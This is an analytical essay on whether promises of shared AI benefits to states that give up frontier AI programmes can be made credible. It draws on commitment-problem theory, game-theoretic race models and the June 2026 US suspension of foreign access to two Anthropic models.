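# Promised AI benefits and the states that give up frontier AI: can the promises be made credible?

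## Why a promise of AI benefits may not outlast a state's leverage

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on an exchange between states. Most states would give up their frontier programmes (national or corporate efforts to build AI at or near the most advanced level) or the right to start one. In return, the party that keeps advanced AI, called the provider, would share the benefits with them. The provider may be a state, a coalition or an international laboratory. A state that gives up its programme is called a renouncing state.

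A renouncing state closes its frontier AI programme at the start, while the provider delivers the promised benefits over many years. At first the provider has a selfish reason to deliver them, because a state that it cheats could go back to building AI. The state's leverage is this ability to harm the provider for breaking its promise, and it probably shrinks as engineers leave, chips age and the frontier advances. A government can foresee this before it signs, and may then turn down a deal that would have left both sides better off had the provider kept its promise.

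Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for about half a century, mostly without AI in mind. Three remedies come up repeatedly. Under escrow, a third party holds assets and releases them when agreed conditions are met. A treaty can fix the amount, payers and recipients of a dividend, so that nobody decides them again each year. An exit right lets a state withdraw from the treaty and its obligations, usually after a notice period.

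### The proposals, and how things stand in December 2026

The starkest proposal, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), is to make one secure laboratory the only institution in the world with authority to conduct advanced AI research. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) A global moratorium would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same laboratory and also makes it responsible for ensuring that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world.

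Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition without a laboratory, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure would encourage other states to join, and economic sanctions could be used if needed. Under the gentler plan in Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 LawAI commentary, states would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, above all with countries that would otherwise miss out. Some plans for slowing AI don't require anyone to give up frontier AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 but publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with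 the leaders, so nobody depends as much on a single provider.

No state has accepted a bargain of this kind, and governments have so far signed only much more modest agreements. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China presents it as a way to promote cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that its headquarters are in Shanghai. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. A day later, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to both on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think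 tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary pledge by Trump and six technology executives, not a deal between states (Silva, *Superintelligence Accord*, 2026). The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, as sharing a risk but continuing to compete. Academic work has not resolved the political obstacle either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states are willing to negotiate, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

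Leverage already shapes thinking about whether to negotiate. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that some American policymakers want to delay talks until their country's lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months, has grown to as much as two years. China might then prefer a deal soon to a more lopsided one later. Mahmood doubts that such a deal would have a precedent, since he finds no case of two unequal states agreeing to regulate a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. That may be right for pairs of states, but it is less convincing as a general rule because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an unequal bargain with many parties. Five powers kept nuclear weapons, the rest agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised help with civil nuclear energy. At least one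 AI proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), uses the treaty's initials in its title.

### What a provider could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible benefits into three kinds:

- resources for developing AI, such as computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods
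- access to advanced AI systems, through applications, paid interfaces or models that anyone can download
- financial proceeds, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue, which might arrive as cash, as shares in the companies or through a global fund

Each kind includes some benefits that a provider can take back and some that it can't. Chips that a state has received sit in its own buildings, but a supplier can switch off access to cloud computing provided through credits. Dennis and colleagues count this among the attractions of the cloud, since the giver can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, though the recipient will see it differently. A downloaded model stays on the recipient's machines, whereas a company decides country by country who may use its online service. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China and Russia.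 A state can keep money it has already received, but next year's transfer depends on who governs the giving country then.

Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege, and that a country that had planned around the benefits might end up more dependent than before. They also give a restriction on developing competing AI models as an example of a condition that could undermine a recipient's independence, and the bargain considered here requires that restriction. A frontier state with geopolitical aims may see the recipient's dependence as an advantage, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter summary of the same research by Clare, Manning and Dennis.

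The case for the bargain is still serious. A state that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to run a risky race, although some formal models of technology races suggest that sharing the wrong things can make a race fiercer. Dennis and colleagues think such a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by competing, "if those commitments are credible". The case depends almost entirely on that condition, and two older bodies of theory explain why it is hard to meet.

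### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if the promiser gains by making it but will later gain by breaking it. The classic analysis, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is about governments and their own citizens. It assumes that everyone agrees on the goal, that the goal never changes, and that the government knows what its policies will do. Even under these assumptions, a government that chooses the best available policy at each moment gets a worse result than it could have.

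People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. In the two-period version of the argument, the best overall plan takes account of how the period-two policy $\pi_2$ affects what people do in period one, written $\partial X_1/\partial \pi_2$. A government that chooses the best policy once period two arrives ignores this effect, because it can no longer change what people did in period one. People in period one can foresee this and act accordingly.

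Two of Kydland and Prescott's examples show how common this problem is. A government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for dams there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they stand. With patents, the government is tempted to withdraw a benefit it promised. It offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

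The patent case is the closer parallel to AI benefits. Like the inventor, the renouncing state has done its part before it receives the full reward, and benefits delivered later cannot cause a renunciation that has already happened. The renouncing state is in a worse position than the inventor, because Kydland and Prescott's government wants what is best for everyone, including the inventor, while a provider has interests of its own and keeps whatever it does not deliver. In their account, the problem arises because nothing makes a future government weigh how its choices affect decisions that others made earlier, in expectation of those choices. A more far-sighted provider would therefore not solve it.

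Their remedy was to bind policy by rules. Within a country, courts and a legislature can enforce a rule, and a government that breaks it may lose in both. There is much less to enforce a treaty between a provider and a much weaker state.

### The commitment problem

International relations theorists found a related problem when they asked why states fight wars. War is destructive, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may hide or misrepresent their strength and resolve, or they may face a commitment problem, in which parties miss a deal that would benefit them all because one of them cannot guarantee how it will act later.

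Fearon's main illustration is preventive war. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. It would gladly promise not to demand more afterwards, but no third party can enforce the promise, and once stronger it will be able to extract more. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are good. Neither side has to be malicious. In Fearon's model, governments understand each other's motives perfectly, and their distrust comes entirely from the situation.

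Fearon also describes a case that fits AI better, in which the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have led or contributed to the war. A frontier AI programme resembles those islands because a state that hands it over also gives up part of its means of insisting on the terms.

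Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that Fearon's cases share one mechanism, and stated when it bites. Let $B$ be the total value of the benefits, present and future, that two parties could divide. Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what each could secure for itself at time $t$ by using force or some other wasteful form of power, and let $\delta$ be a number slightly below one that discounts the future. Bargaining breaks down when

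$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

The left side measures how much stronger party 1 is about to become. The right side is the surplus, which is what the two parties save by not fighting. Party 1 can credibly promise to give up only what it could not later take back. If its strength jumps by more than the surplus, no credible promise is large enough, and party 2 uses its power while it still has it. In the preventive-war case with very patient states, this happens when the rising state's chance of victory increases by more than $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the fraction of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, the increase must exceed 25 percentage points.

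This theory is about more than war. Powell applies it also to coups, civil wars and the efforts of politicians to insulate a policy from their successors. For a state deciding whether to renounce, the equivalent of fighting is to keep its own programme, which secures something but wastes money and adds to whatever dangers a race brings. (It may also come to actual fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* draws on Fearon to argue that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.)

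Under Powell's condition, the more wasteful a race would be, the larger the surplus and the greater the shift in power that a bargain can survive. Fearon found in later work that where small concessions produce only small changes in power, the parties keep bargaining and never fight. The danger comes from sudden jumps in power. This suggests that a state which runs down its programme in stages, collecting benefits at each stage, is safer than one that closes it in a day. It is an open question whether AI capacity can be given up in small enough stages.

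### A worked example

This invented example shows how a promise can fail even though both sides would gain if the provider kept it. A provider promises a renouncing state 10 a year. If the provider stops paying, the state tries to restart its programme, and a successful restart costs the provider 100. The chance of success depends on the state's restart capacity, meaning the people, chips, knowledge and facilities it could use to resume. That chance is 50% in the first year and halves every year. Each year the provider compares the payment with its expected loss from a restart attempt that year.

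| Year | Chance that a restart succeeds | Expected loss if the provider stops | Payment due | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 10 | pays |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | 10 | pays |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 10 | pays |
| 4 | 6.25% | 6.25 | 10 | stops |

In the fourth year the provider saves 10 by stopping and risks only 6.25, so it stops. The state can work this out before it signs, so it expects total payments of only 30 and refuses if its own programme is worth 40. Five years of payments, 50 in all, would have satisfied the state, and the provider would also have gained if it stood to lose more than 50 from the state's programme. The state refuses even if it believes that the provider, when it signs, sincerely intends to pay for all five years.

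The example may even overstate how long a provider would keep paying. A provider that looks further ahead would notice in year three that the threat is about to halve again. Paying 10 now and stopping next year would cost it 16.25 in all, compared with 12.5 for stopping at once. It would therefore stop in year three, a year earlier than in the example, and the state would collect only 20.

On the simple year-by-year comparison, a renouncing state needs surprisingly little leverage. If the provider has 100 at stake and owes 10 each year, it keeps delivering as long as the state's chance of a successful restart stays above 10%. The state has to preserve that modest chance over time, but it does not have to be able to win a race.

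Another option is to make the larger payments first. Payments of 24, 12 and 6 total 42, which is more than the state's programme is worth, and each is smaller than the provider's expected loss that year from withholding it. Even a provider that looks ahead would make all three. But early payment tempts the state to take the money and restart its programme, since after receiving the first 24 it still has a one-in-four chance of restarting successfully the following year. AI may also be badly suited to early payment. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, noted that substantial benefits from AI had not yet fully emerged. If the large gains come late, a promised share of them will fall due when the renouncing state has the least leverage.

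### Four questions for any such promise

The promise in the example fails because the state's leverage fades, the provider holds the money until it is due, nothing enforces the schedule, and the provider gains nothing from paying except that the state doesn't restart its frontier AI development. A real promise may differ on any of these four points, so each is worth checking case by case.

1. Does the renouncing state keep leverage? It may retain restart capacity, or it may have some other hold on the provider. Wiaterek and Snoeij look to a country's place in the AI supply chain and to the size of its market, and give India as an example, at that time OpenAI's second-largest market.

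2. Is the benefit already out of the provider's hands? Chips on the recipient's soil and money in escrow are harder to withhold than a cloud account, though chips need replacing and an escrow agent needs a reason to stay neutral.

3. Do rules fix who pays how much? *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, in which the parties agree to collaborate on establishing measures. A government could pay nothing for years without clearly breaching that.

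4. Does the provider itself gain by continuing? If so, the agreement may be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest with no outside enforcer. The United States shares data from its tracking of objects in space with other governments, China included, because a satellite collision would hurt everyone, as Dennis and colleagues point out. Nobody has to compel it to go on doing so.

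## Models of paying a rival to stay out of a technology race

If a provider gains by delivering what it promised, no outside body has to enforce the promise. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for an AI bargain with this property. In their model, the state leading a technology race keeps sharing some of its discoveries with a state that is behind, and in return that state stays out of the race. They compare this to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their main finding is that shared knowledge can sustain a bargain when money can't, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

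### How the game works

The game is between a leader, which would be the provider in the AI bargain, and a laggard, which would be the renouncing state. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between the two, lies somewhere above the leader's level, but neither state knows how far. Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability $\theta$ of reaching TAI.

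Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability $\nu$. With probability $\phi$ it causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states $\lambda$.
3. If a discovery reaches TAI, neither state has any further moves.
4. Otherwise the leader chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

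The leader earns $\alpha$ per period from a unit of knowledge that only it has. Once both states have the unit, each earns $\alpha/2$ from it, so sharing permanently moves $\alpha/2$ per period from the leader to the laggard. In every period after the first state reaches TAI, that state receives $\tau$ and the other loses $\kappa$. Both states discount the future by a factor $\delta$.

If the states ignore each other's past conduct, they usually race. When basic knowledge is valuable enough, even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps researching, and the race lasts until someone reaches transformative AI. Otherwise, the laggard drops out for good once the gap becomes too wide.

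Under the cooperative deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit for every new unit it discovers, so the gap stays the same. The one exception is the last discovery, which gives the leader TAI and is not matched with a transfer. If the leader ever withholds a unit, or the laggard ever does research, both return to racing permanently, a penalty that game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is believable because, once the race has resumed, neither state can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

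Both can gain from this deal. The leader is certain to reach TAI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager work through one case with $\delta=0.95$, $\nu=0.4$, $\theta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.9$, $\tau=1$ and $\kappa=4$. They set $\lambda\phi$, the expected harm to each state from one state's research in one period, at 0.25. If the leader researches every period, then on average it makes a discovery every 2.5 periods and TAI takes 25 periods.

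At these values, both states cooperate if the gap is 2. The laggard defects if the gap is 1, and the leader defects if it is 3 or more. Solving the model's equations for the same values shows how close some of these decisions are. The totals below are present values in units of one period's research cost. The laggard's totals are for the start of a period, and the leader's are for the moment after a discovery. Both leave out income that a state would receive whether it cooperated or defected.

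| Gap | Laggard accepts deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | leader defects |

The leader saves 0.45 per period forever if it withholds a unit, a saving worth 8.55 today, but it then faces a renewed race. At a gap of 2, the laggard could still overtake it, so the leader would lose slightly more from the race than it saves. At a gap of 3, the risk of being overtaken is smaller and the leader prefers to cheat. Even at a gap of 2, the leader's advantage from keeping its word is only about 3%, so a modest change in any of these values could undo the deal.

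The laggard's total expected payoff is negative even when it cooperates. It expects to receive knowledge worth about 35, but to lose about 34.5 from coming second to TAI and nearly 3 from the leader's failures. It accepts because racing from two units behind would be worse. When it is only one unit behind, its chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race.

Lowering the stakes can prevent agreement. When Stafford and Trager reduce $\kappa$, the penalty for losing the race, from 4 to 1, there is no gap between the leader and the laggard at which both accept the deal. The laggard would now accept it at any distance, since coming second is less harmful. But the leader also has less to fear from coming second. Even when it is only one unit ahead, it gets 27.9 by withholding and 26.8 by sharing, so it withholds.

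More generally, the outcome depends on how much basic AI is worth. If it is worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, because a state that is far behind either drops out or accepts a deal. In a middle range, with high stakes and TAI some way off, only a moderate gap prevents a race. If basic AI is worth too much compared with the harm from failures, the states race regardless of the gap.

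This is discouraging for most states, which are far behind the frontier. In the model, a leader keeps sharing with a distant laggard only if it badly wants to avoid the accidents that the laggard's own research would cause. Such a state has almost no chance of winning, so its leverage would come from the accidents it might cause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also found that states close to parity are the most prone to race. In its model, two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. Both pause without any payment if the harm from losing control of superintelligence is large enough compared with the benefit of winning safely. When one state is far ahead and the harm is intermediate, the frontrunner would pause but the laggard would race in the hope of overtaking it. A payment might change the outcome in that case, since only the laggard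 needs persuading.

### Why payments can unravel

If the leader pays money and keeps its knowledge to itself, the laggard's knowledge stands still while the leader's grows, so the gap widens with every discovery. As it widens, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. If a laggard that is far behind would drop out of a race anyway, the leader can eventually stop paying without setting off a race.

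Suppose the laggard would drop out of the race at a gap of six, so the leader would stop paying it then. At a gap of five, one more discovery by the leader would end the payments, so the laggard does better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four. That gives the laggard a reason to race at three, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier gap, so the two never agree. The laggard loses leverage as the leader moves ahead, even if it keeps all its engineers and chips. Paying everything at the start doesn't help either, since the laggard could take the money and race.

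Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because each transfer brings the laggard forward by as much as the leader has advanced. The gap between them is the same in the twentieth period as in the first, so if the leader found keeping the deal more worthwhile than cheating at the start, it still does.

However, in an extension of the model that allows payments, Stafford and Trager found cases where both kinds of deal work and others where only money does. If discoveries come slowly, a laggard that is one step from losing its payments can still expect to receive them for a long time, so it has no reason to defect early. They also note that money has a practical advantage, because as the gap grows, an unexpected event is less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race.

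When basic discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably far off, the leader can keep the laggard out of the race by sharing knowledge but not by paying it. Fast discoveries make it easy to predict when payments will stop, but they don't change the gap between the two if the leader shares its knowledge. In other cases, a payment deal is possible but only postpones the race, because the leader eventually stops paying even though the laggard will then compete until the end.

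The argument for sharing generously assumes that a laggard can stop research without losing its ability to restart. In the model, the chance of a discovery depends only on the laggard's stock of knowledge, so a laggard that has done no research for twenty periods is as likely to make a discovery in the next one as a laggard with the same knowledge that never stopped. A real state would also need laboratories, chips and people with recent experience. Stafford and Trager note that a deal might let the laggard research related areas that don't bring it too close to TAI, which could preserve some of this capacity. A deal that closed every laboratory would weaken the laggard's threat to resume the race more than their calculations suggest.

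A provider would also have to share real technical knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that it might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. This is hard to reconcile with proposals meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post about how the United States might use AI benefits in diplomacy, distinguishes benefits that roughly preserve the balance of power from those that significantly strengthen the recipient. It suggests that the stronger kind may be necessary to persuade a state to give up an advanced AI programme. The model supports this for a somewhat different reason, because a transfer helps protect the next one only if it improves the laggard's position.

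### When one side can cheat unseen

So far each state has been able to see what the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's knowledge. If the research goes badly, the laggard falls no further behind, and if it goes well, it may reach TAI first. But it can't openly use findings that go beyond what the leader has shared, and a failure would expose it and end the deal. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, and the leader, foreseeing this, shares nothing. For others, the laggard does no secret research, for instance when TAI is many periods away or when failures are likely or damaging. In some cases it would abstain even if nobody could catch it, because research costs money and it receives the leader's knowledge anyway.

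In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything. It therefore cannot check a deal in which the leader shares one old unit for each new one, so the leader has to share one unit at fixed intervals instead. If it misses a transfer, the deal ends. This resembles a treaty-locked dividend, because the laggard only has to notice whether the transfer came. But a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing that the laggard doesn't already know, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so there is always some risk that the deal will collapse. Such deals can still be in both sides' interest when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is moderate, and each one is unlikely to lead to TAI.

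These results show that some deals can survive without inspections of one side, but not that such deals are likely, and neither extension covers the case where both states' conduct is hidden. Secrecy looks more damaging in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), which studies two firms that may hold back because pushing AI too far ahead of safety risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

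### What the model leaves out of the AI bargain

Many proposals would give renouncing states the use of advanced AI without the knowledge of how to build it. A common way is an application programming interface (API), which connects users to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Stafford and Trager mention this option only briefly and group it with payments. That grouping is surely right within their model, because a state can use an API for years without getting any closer to the frontier.

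Many of the possible benefits that Dennis and colleagues list are therefore fragile in the race model. Knowledge of training methods clearly counts as shared technology, but cash, company shares and online access do not. An AI model that a state can download and keep falls in between, because the state may not learn from it how to build a better one. Chips could help a state restart its programme, but the race model does not include them.

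A more serious difficulty is that the game ends once TAI arrives. The laggard keeps earning from the knowledge it has already received, but the leader makes no more transfers and the laggard loses $\kappa$ in every later period. Stafford and Trager therefore show cooperation only before TAI arrives. Their result gives no reason to expect a provider to share the wealth that TAI creates, which is the main thing many AI bargains promise. By then the laggard can no longer threaten to race for TAI, so the leader no longer faces the penalty that made it keep its promises.

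*Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the possibility that very advanced AI would let the leading country break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. The usual ways of making a promise credible, such as inspections, penalties agreed in advance and concern for reputation, might then no longer restrain it. Other governments might refuse to sign if they merely believed that AI would have this effect. A cautious state should therefore judge a knowledge-sharing deal mainly by what it will have received before transformative AI arrives.

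### Why rivals might still agree early

There is a good reason to want a deal while the winner is still unknown, even if the promise becomes so weak once someone has won. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to seize nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

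Suppose each government values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. Its utility is then the logarithm of the resources it controls. The gamble gives it an even chance of 10,000 units, with utility $\log_{10} 10{,}000 = 4$, or 1 unit, with utility $\log_{10} 1 = 0$. The average is 2, which is the utility of 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much, and any split that gives both more than 100 is better for both than the gamble. Matching the gamble for both sides takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, so they can bargain over the other 9,800.

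Now let $p$ be the chance that one particular side wins. That side will accept no less than $10^{4p}$ units, and its rival no less than $10^{4(1-p)}$. What remains is the surplus from a deal:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}$$

The surplus shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, as these rounded figures show.

| Likely winner's chance | Least it accepts | Least its rival accepts | Surplus |
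|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

As one side becomes more confident of winning, it demands much more for giving up the gamble. Its rival's minimum falls, but from 100 units it can fall by only 99, which is too little to offset the increase. When one side has a 99% chance of winning, some deal is still acceptable to both, but the likely winner insists on at least 91% of everything. Both sides will accept an equal split only while each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

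Waiting for more information therefore lowers the expected surplus. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will make one side the 90% favourite, the surplus falls from 9,800 to about 6,000, whichever side the news favours. Forethought shows that the expected surplus also falls when one side is already ahead, provided that both sides agree on the odds. News might then raise the surplus by bringing the odds closer to even, but on average the possible gain is smaller than the possible loss.

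The leading side may still want to wait. If the two sides would split the surplus in the same proportions whenever they signed, delay would favour the likely winner. This is consistent with Mahmood's report that some American policymakers want a longer lead before talks begin. But the weaker side could offer the leader a larger share of today's surplus, enough to make an early deal better for both.

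These gains depend heavily on the logarithm. A government that valued every unit equally would put the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its half of an equal split, and the surplus would disappear. But the example ignores the cost of racing and the danger of war or disaster, which would strengthen the case for a deal. A deal is also possible when both governments are quite overconfident. If each believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand about 3,980 units and they could still agree. If the two are equally overconfident, agreement becomes impossible only once each puts its own chance above about 92.5%.

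The calculation assumes that both sides keep the deal. Forethought accepts that a power confident of taking almost everything would have a strong reason to defect, but is "more hopeful than not" that new means of enforcement, some of them using AI, could prevent this. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* would prefer the two powers to agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that people know how to do it safely. While that agreement held, neither side would have winnings that it could refuse to share.

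A small change to the example shows how much doubt a renouncing state could tolerate. Suppose the state gives up an even chance of winning in return for a promise of 5,000 units, and is left with 1 unit if the provider breaks the promise. The 5,000 units have a utility of about 3.7, against 2 for the gamble, so the state should sign only if it thinks the provider is at least 54% likely to pay. A state with a 10% chance of winning gives up a gamble worth only 0.4, so it should sign if payment is more than about 11% likely. Weak states can therefore reasonably accept quite doubtful promises. In Stafford and Trager's model, though, a leader usually has least reason to keep its word to a rival that is far behind.

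## The June 2026 suspension of two American AI models

A state that uses another country's AI through an API depends on the company that runs the model and on the government that regulates that company. In June 2026 the US government ordered an end to all foreign use of two leading American models, and they were offline within hours. It lifted the order 18 days later. No state had given up a frontier programme in return for these models, but the episode is evidence of how assured access (a promise that a state may keep using another country's AI models or hardware) might fail.

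### From the order to the return of access

On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately barred every foreign national from using either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Yasmine Abdillahi writes for the Atlantic Council that the order came with no advance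 notice and no date for restoring access, and that African governments learned of it from the news.

The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a grave problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Other departments had not reviewed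 the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Access came back in stages, and American institutions were first.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public | a small group of partners |
| 12 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 June | no customers | more than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | customers worldwide | approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion |

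The figure for 26 June comes from Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. That day's letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved institutions. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in a letter seen by Reuters (*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, carried in The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also added a safeguard and promised government evaluators more early access to new models. Anthropic made all these commitments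 to the US government, and none gave foreign users a right to notice before another suspension. Because the two sides settled the matter through private letters, outsiders don't know what standard the government applied in stopping or releasing the models, as the Center for Data Innovation complained.

### The legal instrument, and who could challenge it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter relied on two powers. One is a section of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might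 reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never used either power to impose a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power. Rozenshtein still thought it plausible that the government had the authority.

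No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit began 11 days after the order and access was back a week later, so ordinary litigation is probably too slow to constrain short suspensions. A ministry or hospital abroad was in an even weaker position, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic, and Abdillahi found that foreign institutions had no opportunity to appeal.

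### What other governments and researchers concluded

The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were suspended. President Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but described its response as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told Fortune that Europe's dependence was something "we have always known, but never really felt" (*Anthropic shutdown sparks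 global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026).

Macron also appealed to American self-interest. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. If he is right, access is partly self-enforcing, because the United States loses customers whenever it interrupts the service. But that pressure depends on customers having other suppliers, and a treaty that closed every other frontier programme would remove most of it.

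Abdillahi's precedent from the 1990s supports the same conclusion. At the time, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and foreign customers received deliberately weakened products or none. In her account, the United States relaxed the controls because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, Europe acted together and American companies wanted to sell. EU members won relief first, and African states later benefited from terms they had not shaped. She therefore urges African governments to negotiate as a bloc now, since building their own AI capacity could take five to ten years.

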